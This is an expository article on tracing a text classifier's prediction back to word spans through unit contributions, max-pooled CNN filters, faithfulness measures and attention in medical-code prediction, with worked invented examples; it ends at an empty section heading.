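# Explaining a single text classification by tracing the strongest internal units back to word spans

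## How a prediction is traced back to word spans

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. A shop may use one to sort reviews into positive and negative, and a hospital may use one to attach billing codes to discharge notes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn words into numbers and compute a label from them in many arithmetical steps. They output the label without an explanation, so anyone who wants to contest it, or to check that it wasn't based on something irrelevant, needs to know which words led to it.

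One family of methods traces a prediction back to word spans in two steps. These methods first pick the internal components that added most to the predicted category, then find the words that drove each component. The result is a short list of spans, or runs of adjacent words, to highlight in the text. This list is a *local explanation*, meaning that it explains one prediction on one text, not the model as a whole. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) use the term this way in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, and call fragments that favour the predicted class *evidence* and those that count against it *counter-evidence*.

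A word that usually has a strong effect on a model's predictions can have almost none in a particular text. An undated blog post, *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing*, describes a network that predicts ratings from reviews of Scotch whisky. On its own, the word "complex" raises the predicted rating strongly. In one long, enthusiastic review, removing it would barely have changed the prediction, because the review contained several other positive words. When the review was cut to its first few sentences, "complex" became important again.

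### From words to a score

A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector, a list of tens or hundreds of numbers. These vectors are the input to a set of *units*, internal components that each produce a single number. A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a particular text. For example, one unit might have a high activation when a text contains something like "very good" and an activation near zero otherwise.

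In the simplest case the units feed a linear output layer. For each class, every unit has an *output weight*, a number that training sets once and that stays the same for all texts. The layer multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b

Here w is a weight, a is an activation, m is the number of units and b is a constant called the bias. With two classes, one score is enough. The probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

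Each product wⱼaⱼ is the *contribution* of unit j. The layer only adds, so the contributions and the bias sum exactly to the score. This exactness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it applies only to the last layer. Working out how the words produced an activation is a separate and often harder problem.

### The procedure

Stripped of what is special to any one system, the trace runs as follows.

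1. Run the classifier on the text and record the predicted class and every unit's activation.
2. Score each unit for that class, normally by its contribution.
3. Keep the k units with the highest scores, where k is a small number such as three.
4. For each of these units, find the words that drove its activation.
5. List the resulting spans, or merge the ones that overlap, and highlight them.

Step 4 is easy when a unit uses max-pooling, which passes on only its highest response anywhere in the text, because the span is the place where that maximum occurred. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) use this property in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* to trace convolutional filters, units that slide over the text a few words at a time. Each pooled value comes from exactly one n-gram (a span of n words), and n-grams that produce no filter's maximum have no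 influence on the decision. Units that combine information from the whole text can't be traced to a single span this way, so tracing them requires another method to divide an activation among words.

This procedure can't be credited to a single paper. Jacovi and colleagues mention earlier attempts that traced n-grams back from the pooling layer, and other papers apply the procedure to different kinds of unit. For example, *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses learned concept units, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features (a few active components out of thousands) to explain why a detector flags a text as machine-written.

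### Weight, activation and contribution

An invented example shows what can go wrong in steps 2 and 3. The text is "the plot is not very good", the class in question is "positive", and the classifier has four units and no bias.

| Unit | Span that drove it | Output weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "the plot" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | "very good" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
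| C | "not very" | −1.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| D | "not very good" | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, which gives a probability of about 0.55. The classifier calls the sentence positive, narrowly and wrongly.

A ranking by output weight puts unit A first, so the explanation would be "the plot". But A hardly responded to this sentence, and a large weight on a tiny activation adds almost nothing to the score. When ranking input variables, *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) similarly discounts a high positive weight if the variable's average value is close to zero. A ranking by activation puts C first. C did matter, but activation alone does not show direction, and "not very" pushed the score down. Only the contribution combines size and direction, and it ranks the units B, D, A, C for the positive class.

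In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) made a similar comparison on GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They ranked its neurons in several ways, switched off the top ten under each ranking, and measured the probability the model still gave to the true last word of each of ten hateful sentences. That probability averaged 0.987 with the ten largest-weight neurons off, 0.007 with the ten most active neurons off, and 0.396 with the top ten by weight size times activation off.

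The first number fits the invented example well. The last shows the product doing worse than plain activation, but this is little evidence against signed contributions. The product in this test used only the size of a neuron's output vector and ignored its direction, so it could not separate neurons that favour the right word from neurons that oppose it. The test also used only ten sentences, and next-word prediction instead of classification. It does count against ranking by weight.

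Weights between units have the same problem. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a unit in a language model that responds to "plots" and "plotted" and connects strongly to a later unit that responds to Python plotting code. The later unit stayed inactive when the model received those words on their own, so although the connection looks sensible, the weights alone were not enough to tell whether it meant anything.

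A unit's contribution depends on which activation value is treated as zero. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which deals with image classifiers, rescales every activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data before multiplying it by the weight. A below-average activation then becomes negative, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives positive support for the class. In one of the paper's examples, the absence of "a rosy breast" counts in favour of a red-headed woodpecker. With raw activations, a unit that stayed at zero would have contributed nothing.

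The other complication is that the feature that adds most to the score may not be the one whose value is enough to guarantee the class. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) gives an example of a linear classifier with two features, weights of −0.8 and 2, and a constant of 0.05. For an input with values 0.0526 and 0.3, the contributions are about −0.04 and 0.6, so the second feature has both the larger weight and the larger contribution. Suppose both features can range from 0 to 1. If the second feature is fixed at 0.3, a high value of the first can still push the score below zero. If the first is fixed at 0.0526, the score stays above zero whatever the second one's value, so the first feature's value guarantees the class even though its contribution is small and negative.

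"Weight" also has another meaning in this field. An *attention weight* is the share, between 0 and 1, that a model gives to one position when it averages information over a text. The model computes a matching score mₚ for every position p and converts the scores into shares:

αₚ = exp(mₚ) / (exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + … + exp(m_T))

T is the number of positions, and the attention weights add up to 1. Unlike an output weight, an attention weight changes with every text. It doesn't by itself measure a position's contribution to the class score, because the model multiplies it by a vector of information from that position. A weight of 0.9 on a vector that has no bearing on the class adds nothing to the score. The vector at the position of "good" may also already hold information about its neighbours by the time the model averages the vectors.

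### What a top-k list leaves out

Suppose the explanation of the invented sentence shows only the two largest positive contributions, from "very good" and "not very good". It leaves out unit C, whose contribution is the largest of the four in size, so the reader can't see why the probability is so close to 0.5. The contributions total 2.0 in favour and 1.8 against. Without C, the score would be 2.0 and the probability about 0.88.

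B and D together add 1.8 and C subtracts 1.8, so the total of 0.2 equals A's contribution. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, C can equally be cancelled against A, D and most of B, which leaves a small part of "very good" as the deciding factor. The match with A is therefore not evidence that "the plot" decided the prediction.

One fix is to rank units by absolute size, as *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* does. The top two are then C and B, and the reader now sees "not very". But those two contributions add up to −0.6, which points to the negative class, while the classifier predicted positive. The missing 0.8 comes from the units below the cut. Both a ranking by size and a separate list of counter-evidence should therefore include the total contribution of the units they omit.

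Cancellation can also happen further inside a network, where no list of contributions shows it. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a unit in an image classifier that was strongly active but contributed little to the correct class. Its pathways to the output were individually strong but pushed in opposite directions.

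### When spans overlap

The spans of B and D share the words "very good", which occur only once in the sentence, so a reader could mistake one piece of evidence for two. Real classifiers often produce overlapping spans like these. For one negative electronics review, three of the ten filters in a small model from Jacovi and colleagues picked out "product sucked was", "sucked was not" and "was not loud". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noticed that repetitive and overlapping n-grams reduced the amount of useful information that one of their methods displayed.

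Another method merges the spans. It gives each word the sum of the effects of all the n-grams that contain it, then shows the non-overlapping n-grams with the highest totals. In the invented sentence, counting only positive contributions, "very" and "good" get 1.8 each and "not" gets 0.6, so the method selects "not very good". This removes the repetition but presents "not very good" as the reason for a positive label.

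Including unit C helps, because the totals become −1.2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1.8 for "good", which fairly reflects how "not" and "good" push the score in opposite directions. However, the word totals no longer add up to the score, because a three-word span is counted three times. Dividing each contribution equally among its words restores the sum, though nothing in the classifier justifies an equal division.

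Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. Units that respond to nearly the same words have correlated activations, and training may split the weight between them in many ways. If B had a weight of 1.2 and D a weight of 0, the score of this sentence would be unchanged, but the two strongest positive spans would be "very good" and "the plot". *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) notes that reading importance from weights ignores such correlations, and calls this a practical shortcoming.

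### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to measure them

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to humans, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

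The word ranking that agrees best with human annotators is not always the most faithful to the classifier. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared ways of ranking words for a film-review classifier in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which annotators had marked the supporting passages. On agreement with the annotators, where 1 is perfect, attention weights scored 0.417 and LIME, a method that perturbs the text and fits a simple model to the changes, scored 0.280. A random ranking scored 0.259. On *comprehensiveness*, one of their two measures of faithfulness, LIME led with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights.

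Both measures change the text and rerun the classifier. Let p(x) be the probability of the originally predicted class on the full text x, and let R be the set of words in the explanation.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the explaining words weakens the prediction. Low *sufficiency* means that these words alone nearly reproduce the prediction, so a lower score is better, despite the name. If a method scores every word, the user must first choose how many words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

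For the invented sentence, we assume that a unit's value drops to zero unless its whole span is present, though a real unit might instead take its value from the next-best span. Three candidate explanations then score as follows.

| Words in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "the plot" | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| "very good" | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| "not very good" | 0.00 | 0.05 |

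"The plot" scores highest on comprehensiveness. Deleting "not very good", the phrase most people would choose, does not change the probability, because it removes B, C and D together and their contributions cancel. "Very good" scores highest on sufficiency, because the classifier is more confident about that fragment than about the whole sentence.

The two measures can disagree even without the cancellation that causes the trouble in this example. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score. Two explanations select two features each. On a probability scale, the first has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and the second has 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better by sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second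 is better by comprehensiveness, where higher is better, so the ranking depends partly on which measure is chosen.

Papers also use different formulas under the same names. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the probability version to language models, using the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted label changes or stays the same, and treats higher sufficiency as better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes removing the features with the largest attributions in magnitude, whereas Shanklin and colleagues take the highest signed values. In the invented sentence, that choice determines whether unit C is part of the explanation.

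These tests all delete words. Ranjbar and colleagues instead switch off the units that most support a prediction and compare the effect with switching off equally many random units. In the invented classifier, switching off B and D lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.17, so the trace found units the prediction depends on. Deleting the words in the spans of B and D changes nothing, because the same words also activate C.

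## Filters in a product-review classifier

In the invented example, each unit came with the span that activated it. Among real networks, convolutional text classifiers come closest to this, because max-pooling ties each unit to a single span. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) notes that recurrent networks and transformers, which can link words far apart in a text, outperform them and are used more often. Convolutional classifiers are still a good place to start, because any problem with tracing their units to spans can't come from an approximation.

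Jacovi and colleagues trained small networks of this kind to label reviews as positive or negative. They used about 10,000 short film reviews, 200,000 reviews of electronic products and 560,000 Yelp reviews of businesses.

### From a span to a class score

Each word enters the network as a vector of 50 numbers. A filter that is three words wide consists of three more vectors of that length, one for each of its *slots*. The filter slides along the text and lines up its slots with three adjacent words at a time. In each slot it multiplies the word's vector by the slot's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is the *slot score* of the word, and the span's score is the sum of its slot scores:

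Fᵢⱼ = xᵢ·fⱼ₁ + xᵢ₊₁·fⱼ₂ + xᵢ₊₂·fⱼ₃

Here xᵢ is the vector of the word at position i, and fⱼ₁, fⱼ₂ and fⱼ₃ are the slots of filter j. Max-pooling keeps the filter's best score, and a further step called ReLU replaces a negative result with zero:

aⱼ = max(0, highest Fᵢⱼ over all positions i)

The linear output layer works as before, except that each class has its own output weights and its own score.

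Tracing the class score back to individual words takes only arithmetic. The class score is a sum of contributions, one per filter. Each filter's activation is the score of one span, and that score is a sum of three slot scores, one per word. Some versions also add a constant, or bias, to each filter, and this is the only part that doesn't belong to any word. The bias is the same for every span, so it doesn't affect which span scores highest.

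With two classes and two output scores, only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) gives the output weights of two filters from a similar classifier of restaurant reviews. One has a weight of 0.137 for the positive class and −0.135 for the negative class, so it clearly favours the positive class. The other has weights of 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative, so an activation of 2 would add about 0.42 to the positive score and 0.77 to the negative one. A ranking by contribution to the positive score would list this second filter as support for a positive label, although it makes that label less likely.

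Measured accuracy also depends on whether an explanation targets the raw class score or the class probability. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and classified the result. They checked whether each explanation's top-ranked word came from a document with the predicted label. They scored words by gradient times input, which multiplies each input number by the rate at which the output changes with it. On Yelp reviews, with two classes, explaining a convolutional network's raw class score succeeded 86% of the time and explaining its class probability 95%, compared with 66% for a randomly chosen word. With twenty newsgroup topics the order reversed, at 89% for the raw score and 81% for the probability. Poerner and colleagues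 suspect that a network with only two classes has little need to separate evidence for one class from evidence against the other.

Jacovi and colleagues assign each filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. This gives the correct direction of the effect in both restaurant examples but does not measure its size.

### Ten filters on one negative review

Jacovi and colleagues classified the negative electronics review mentioned earlier with a model of only ten filters, which they trained to illustrate the trace. The review begins "this product sucked was not loud at all lights did n't work" and soon adds "overall a bad product". It has no punctuation, and the software splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't". The table lists each filter's winning span and the sum of its slot scores. A dash stands for the blank padding before the first word.

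| Filter | Class | Winning span | Slot scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | negative | "did n't work" | 1.21 + 0.97 + 2.65 | 4.83 |
| 8 | negative | "a bad product" | −0.45 + 3.08 + 1.32 | 3.95 |
| 6 | positive | "work overall a" | −0.25 + 4.05 − 0.21 | 3.59 |
| 7 | negative | "was not loud" | −0.33 + 2.85 + 0.52 | 3.04 |
| 5 | negative | "sucked was not" | 0.98 + 0.59 + 1.32 | 2.89 |
| 1 | positive | "overall a bad" | 2.53 + 1.40 − 1.16 | 2.77 |
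| 2 | negative | "lights did n't" | −0.33 + 1.12 + 1.63 | 2.42 |
| 0 | positive | "product sucked was" | 0.12 + 2.05 + 0.10 | 2.27 |
| 9 | positive | "— — this" | 0.38 + 0.15 + 1.66 | 2.19 |
| 3 | negative | "— this product" | −0.20 + 1.43 + 0.51 | 1.74 |

The paper gives each filter's class but not its output weights, so the sums only total the filters' activations and don't show which span influenced the classification most.

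The slot scores are still informative. "Did n't work" gets more than half of its score from "work", a word that sounds positive on its own. "A bad product" gets most of its score from "bad". "Sucked was not" runs across two separate complaints, that the product sucked and that it wasn't loud, and "not" adds the most to its score. "Sucked" has its highest slot score in filter 0, so a plainly negative word raises the activation of a filter that favours the positive label. The word also supports the negative label through filter 5, and we can't tell which effect is larger without the output weights.

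The spans "did n't work" (filter 4) and "lights did n't" (filter 2) share the words "did n't". These words contribute 2.18 of the 4.83 total in filter 4. In filter 2 they contribute 2.75, which exceeds the span's total of 2.42 because "lights" contributes -0.33. Showing both spans would count the same failure twice. Each filter's scores must be multiplied by its output weight before they are added across filters, so the unweighted sum of 2.60 for "n't" isn't useful.

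### Spans that win by default

Max-pooling selects a filter's highest-scoring span even when the text contains nothing that resembles what the filter usually responds to. Unless that span scores below zero, its score goes into the decision. "— — this" looks like such a span, since it consists of the padding and the first word of the review. Jacovi and colleagues call these spans *accidental*, in contrast to *deliberate* spans, which are selected because the filter scores them highly.

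The second example, a review that the model correctly classified as positive, shows how odd the accidental spans can look. The review praises a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Six of the ten filters belong to the negative class, and all six had a winning span, including "good protection". An explanation that listed every winning span would therefore present that phrase as evidence against the product. "Very well" won in both a positive-class and a negative-class filter, but its sums differ, at 5.78 in the positive-class filter and 1.41 in the negative-class one. In this review, the six negative-class filters have activations between 0.92 and 2.11, and the four positive-class filters between 2.51 and 5.78.

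The remedy in the paper is a separate threshold for each filter. The procedure first runs the network over many reviews and records two things for each filter: its activation, and whether the network's prediction matched the filter's class. The *purity* of a threshold t is then a simple proportion:

purity(t) = (reviews with activation ≥ t and a matching prediction) / (all reviews with activation ≥ t)

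Suppose a negative-class filter reaches an activation of 2 or more on 100 reviews, and the network classifies 60 of them as negative. Purity at 2 is then 0.60. If the filter reaches 3 or more on 40 reviews, and the network classifies 30 of those as negative, purity at 3 is 0.75. Jacovi and colleagues used the lowest threshold at which purity was high enough, and found that a purity of 0.75 worked well.

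To check that activations below the threshold don't matter, they set all of them to zero and ran the classifier again. On the film reviews, this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy went up slightly. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99% of its activations, so the filter was in effect unnecessary. They report similar results for the electronics reviews.

In the negative review above, three spans pass their filters' thresholds: "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product". The explanation no longer includes the blank padding or "lights did n't", which overlaps with "did n't work". The overlap is removed only because "lights did n't" falls below its filter's threshold; the method allows two overlapping spans to pass. Each filter has its own threshold, so "sucked was not" passes with a sum of 2.89 while "was not loud" fails with 3.04.

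This works well against accidental spans, but it leaves out seven values that the original classifier used. Those values make up about 61% of the total activation in the table, though how much of the class score they account for depends on the missing output weights. They include all four positive-class spans, so the reader sees no counter-evidence. The shortened list is an exact explanation of a different classifier, one that sets low activations to zero. In the accuracy test, the two classifiers did about equally well over a whole dataset, but they may still disagree on individual reviews, because some predictions could have become wrong while others became right.

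The appropriate purity level also varies, so Jacovi and colleagues recommend choosing it separately for each model and dataset. When a model has more filters, each one matches the final prediction less closely, so the same purity level discards more spans.

### Filters with several meanings

People often describe a filter by its highest-scoring spans, assuming it detects one kind of phrase. To test this assumption, Jacovi and colleagues took all the spans that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by their slot scores. Two spans with similar totals can fall into different groups if their scores come from different slots.

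The spans for one positive-class filter in the Yelp model fall into two groups. The larger group, with 83% of the spans, contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", which score highest in the last slot. The other 17% begin with words like "go wrong". For example, "go wrong when" has slot scores of 3.97, 4.12 and −0.40, totaling 7.69.

"Go wrong" activates a positive filter because Yelp reviewers mostly write that you "can't go wrong" with something. The filter responds most strongly when "go" is in its first slot, which leaves the negation just outside the span. An explanation that highlights "go wrong when" as a reason for a positive label is accurate, because that span produced the activation. A reader will probably think the explanation has failed, though, because it doesn't show the common phrasing in the training data that makes the span positive. The classifier's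 reliance on that phrasing is also a weakness, since the span would get the same score in a complaint that things "go wrong when" the restaurant is busy.

Thresholds don't help with this, since the spans in both groups passed them. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg suggest describing each filter by listing its groups, with examples of each. That makes the grouping method part of the explanation, and they warn in the notes to their published code that "clustering is not an exact science".

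Mixed filters also make the classifier harder to correct. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues showed people the spans that each filter had selected from the training texts, then switched off the filters that people judged irrelevant to their class. In one task, the classifier labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. Some filters responded to spans such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which combine gender and occupation. Most of the online workers judged these filters relevant, so they stayed on. Switching off the filters judged irrelevant, about 11 of 30, still reduced the gender bias. A measure of the gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the matching measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

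One annotator then switched off every filter whose main spans contained any gendered word. That reduced the bias further, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

The same approach worked less well for detecting abusive language. The workers' choices made the gender bias worse, partly because they left on filters for spans such as "these girls are terrible". Switching off every filter that involved gendered words removed 18 of the 30 and lowered F1 on the original dataset by about 4%. Switching off a whole filter removes the useful part of its response along with the harmful part. Later work on sparse features tries to avoid such mixtures.

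### Words that must not be there

The slots can also lower a span's score when they contain certain words. Jacovi and colleagues took spans that scored well in a filter and searched for versions, with one word changed, that scored below the threshold. They call these changed spans *negative n-grams*. The table shows some from one filter in the electronics model.

| Span | Slot scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
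| "'m really pleased" | 2.59 + 1.86 + 5.05 | 9.50 |
| "'m not pleased" | 2.59 − 3.40 + 5.05 | 4.24 |
| "is surprisingly good" | 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 | 9.42 |
| "is not good" | 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 | 1.70 |

In "'m really pleased", the filter responds to "pleased" and to the absence of "not" in the middle slot. The word "really" adds 1.86 to the score, but replacing it with "not" would lower the score by 5.26. A highlighter would show "really" as a minor part of the evidence and miss the absence of "not", because it can only show words that are in the text.

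The same problem arises in the opposite case, when a review says "is not good". This filter may well score another span higher. The trace then reports that span, and "not" doesn't appear in the explanation even though it kept "is not good" from being selected. If "is not good" is selected, it falls below the threshold and is dropped at the next step. Thresholds therefore don't reveal the role of negation and can even hide it. Jacovi and colleagues propose marking such suppressed spans separately in the explanation, although their published code doesn't include this step.

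Image classifiers behave similarly. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit as encoding the absence of something if its activation falls when that thing is added. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last main layer of several networks and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the unit least. Standard explanations of the original images could not have shown this, because the suppressing pattern wasn't in those images.

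Hesse and colleagues recommend also computing the explanation for a class on inputs from other classes, where the suppressing pattern is present and gets a negative score. For the review classifier, this would mean tracing the positive-class filters on negative reviews too. The researchers tested the idea only on images, but the filter in the table behaves as they describe, and its slot scores measure the suppression.

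### Word combinations that nobody writes

Since slot scores add up, choosing the highest-scoring word for each slot gives a filter's highest possible score. Jacovi and colleagues did this for the electronics model and compared the results with the highest-scoring spans in real reviews. For one filter, the best real span was "poorly designed junk", which scored 7.31, and the best possible span was "poorly displaying landfill", which scored 10.28. On average, the best real spans scored about 30% less than the best possible ones.

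Part of the gap comes from the two findings above. A filter that detects several kinds of phrase can't match them all in one span, and a slot can block "not" without giving any real word a high score. The rest of the gap is closer to noise. In a filter whose best real span is "still working perfect", the word "crt", a type of old display, has the second-highest score in the first slot. Since "crt" rarely or never occurs there next to other high-scoring words, a span containing it is hardly ever the filter's highest-scoring span in a review, so training does little to correct its score. A list of the best words for each slot is therefore a poor description of what a filter does on real text.

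Someone could fool the classifier by adding to a review a few meaningless words that push a filter far above its normal range. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but leave testing it to future work. Thresholds wouldn't prevent it, because they set a minimum activation but no maximum. The trace should still make such words fairly easy to spot. If a nonsensical span produces the highest activation in a filter with a large output weight, it will be near the top of the list, where a reader can see that something is wrong.

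### From spans to single words

Two other groups used the same architecture but divided the class score among individual words. In *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) call their method *convolution attribution*. It computes each word's share of the winning span's score, leaving out the bias, and multiplies that share by the filter's contribution to the class. A word's final value is the sum of these products over all the winning spans that contain it.

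In "did n't work", the shares are 25% for "did", 20% for "n't" and 55% for "work". In "lights did n't", they are −14%, 46% and 67%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. If the output weights are known, multiplying each share by its filter's contribution and then adding the results gives "n't" a proper total across the two filters. This accounts for words that appear in both phrases, but the totals no longer show the phrases themselves. Cheng and colleagues warn that the values may be wrong if a filter's scores are negative everywhere in the text, and suggest adding a ReLU step to prevent this.

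Their evidence for the explanations consists of examples. In one, a question classifier predicted with more than 99% confidence that "how long would it take to get from earth to mars" asks for a number, and the trace attributed this prediction almost entirely to "how long". They did not test whether removing such words changes the predictions.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, had already run that kind of test on a larger network, with 800 two-word filters and twenty newsgroup topics. Their method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, passes the class score back through the network and gives each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. At the max-pooling step, the span that produced the maximum receives the entire share. The method differs from convolution attribution mainly in dividing a unit's bias equally among its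 inputs.

Researchers deleted up to 50 words per document in order of relevance. On documents the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell faster than when they ranked words by squared gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's vector. On misclassified documents, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class first, and accuracy rose. Deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients helped less than deleting words at random. A squared gradient has no sign, so it can't distinguish words that count against a class from words that hardly matter.

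For this type of network, the choice between methods often makes little difference. Poerner and colleagues found that relevance propagation and gradient times input had almost identical success rates on their convolutional networks. This is because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so both methods recover nearly the same sum of products.

A longer follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), compared the network with a linear classifier that only counts words. Both were about 80% accurate. In the document shown in the paper, the linear classifier gave high relevance to words such as "the" and "is", while the network highlighted fewer words, mostly on topic. Arras and colleagues attribute this to max-pooling, because each filter selects only one place in the document.

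That makes the highlights easier to read, but it can also leave out repeated evidence. If a review says "did n't work" three times, filter 4 gives all three the same score and the trace highlights one. Deleting that one would leave the filter's activation unchanged, because two identical spans remain.

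## Text snippets that justify medical codes

A hospital discharge summary gets many labels, unlike a review, which gets one label that a single list of spans can explain. Coders assign the summary a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for each diagnosis and procedure, and the hospital uses these codes for billing. Anyone checking them needs separate supporting text for each code.

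Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built CAML, a convolutional network that assigns medical codes to hospital discharge summaries. They trained it on 47,724 summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a single hospital. The average summary has 1,485 words and about 16 of the 8,922 possible codes. On average, 71% of the eight codes that CAML ranks highest for a summary are correct, compared with 58% for an ordinary max-pooling network and 54% for logistic regression, which uses only the presence or absence of each word.

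### One set of attention weights per code

CAML's filters slide over the text like those in the review classifier. At each position n they produce a list of activations hₙ, one number per filter. CAML then averages these lists over the whole text instead of keeping each filter's maximum, and it uses a different set of attention weights for every code. For one code, the computation is:

αₙ = exp(u·hₙ) / (exp(u·h₁) + … + exp(u·h_N))

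v = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_N h_N

score = β·v + b

N is the number of positions. Each code has its own learned u, β and b, where u sets the attention weights, β holds the output weights and b is the bias. The same function as before turns the score into a probability.

To explain a code, Mullenbach and colleagues find the position with the largest attention weight αₙ and return the 4-gram there, with five words on either side for context. This skips the first half of the usual trace, which selects filters. Skipping it is reasonable for CAML because the tuned model has only 50 filters for 8,922 codes, so many codes must share each filter.

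In *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, Hu and Teng (2021) instead used a much wider layer of filters and predicted only the 50 most common codes. They reasoned that each filter would respond to one kind of snippet, so "large mucus plug" and "big mucus plug" would activate the same filter and an unrelated phrase would not. The Yelp filter that responded to both "am so grateful" and "go wrong" is a reason to doubt this. DILA, a later coding model, replaces such mixed units with sparse features.

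CAML's rule also relies on the attention weight alone, which isn't a position's full contribution. In CAML that contribution is easy to calculate, because the score is a sum over positions:

score = α₁(β·h₁) + α₂(β·h₂) + … + α_N(β·h_N) + b

The rule uses αₙ but not β·hₙ. If β·hₙ is negative at the most attended position, that position counts against the code. In a network this shallow, multiplying αₙ by β·hₙ fixes the problem, despite the wider dispute over whether attention weights explain anything.

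The 4-gram may also be too short. CAML's tuned filters are ten words wide, so each attention weight depends on ten words. Mullenbach and colleagues chose 4-grams for the explanations because a human reader would probably pick out a phrase of about that length. They don't say whether they retrained CAML with narrower filters. If they did, the explanations come from a different network than the one whose accuracy they report. Otherwise, the 4-gram omits six of the ten words, though the surrounding context includes most or all of those six, depending on how the software aligns the window with the position.

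Wide filters can also spread the attention on one informative phrase over several positions, because neighbouring 10-word windows share nine words. An isolated position elsewhere can then have the largest single weight even if the phrase has more attention in total.

### A trace that uses only the output weights

For comparison, Mullenbach and colleagues also traced the max-pooling network. Here each filter j takes its activation from a single position, aⱼ. For a given code, they score position i like this:

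importance(i) = sum of βⱼ over all filters j with aⱼ = i

The method then returns the 4-gram with the highest importance. Because importance is a sum, when several filters pick exactly the same 4-gram, the phrase appears once and gets credit for all of them. But the sum leaves out the activations, and a position's real contribution is the sum of βⱼ times the activation of filter j.

An invented example shows how much this can matter.

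| 4-gram | Output weights of the filters that chose it | Their activations | Sum of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was transferred to the" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| "reduced ejection fraction on" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| "severe systolic dysfunction with" | 1.0, −0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The two rankings are opposites. "Was transferred to the" comes first by weight because three filters have their maximum there, although none of them responds strongly. "Severe systolic dysfunction with" comes last because a weight of −0.8 cancels most of the 1.0, although the filter with the negative weight is barely active. The first kind of error is probably common, because each of the tuned max-pooling network's 500 filters must have its maximum somewhere in every summary, and many such maxima were accidental in the review classifier.

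How often the ranking changes depends on the function the network applies after the convolution, which the paper describes only as nonlinear. Tanh, for example, caps the activation at 1. In a long document, most filters will then have an activation close to the cap on at least one span, so the weights alone give nearly the right order. ReLU has no cap, so the error could be large. Mullenbach and colleagues don't compare the two rankings, so when this trace returns a poor snippet, the error may come from the formula rather than the network.

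### Four snippets for one heart failure code

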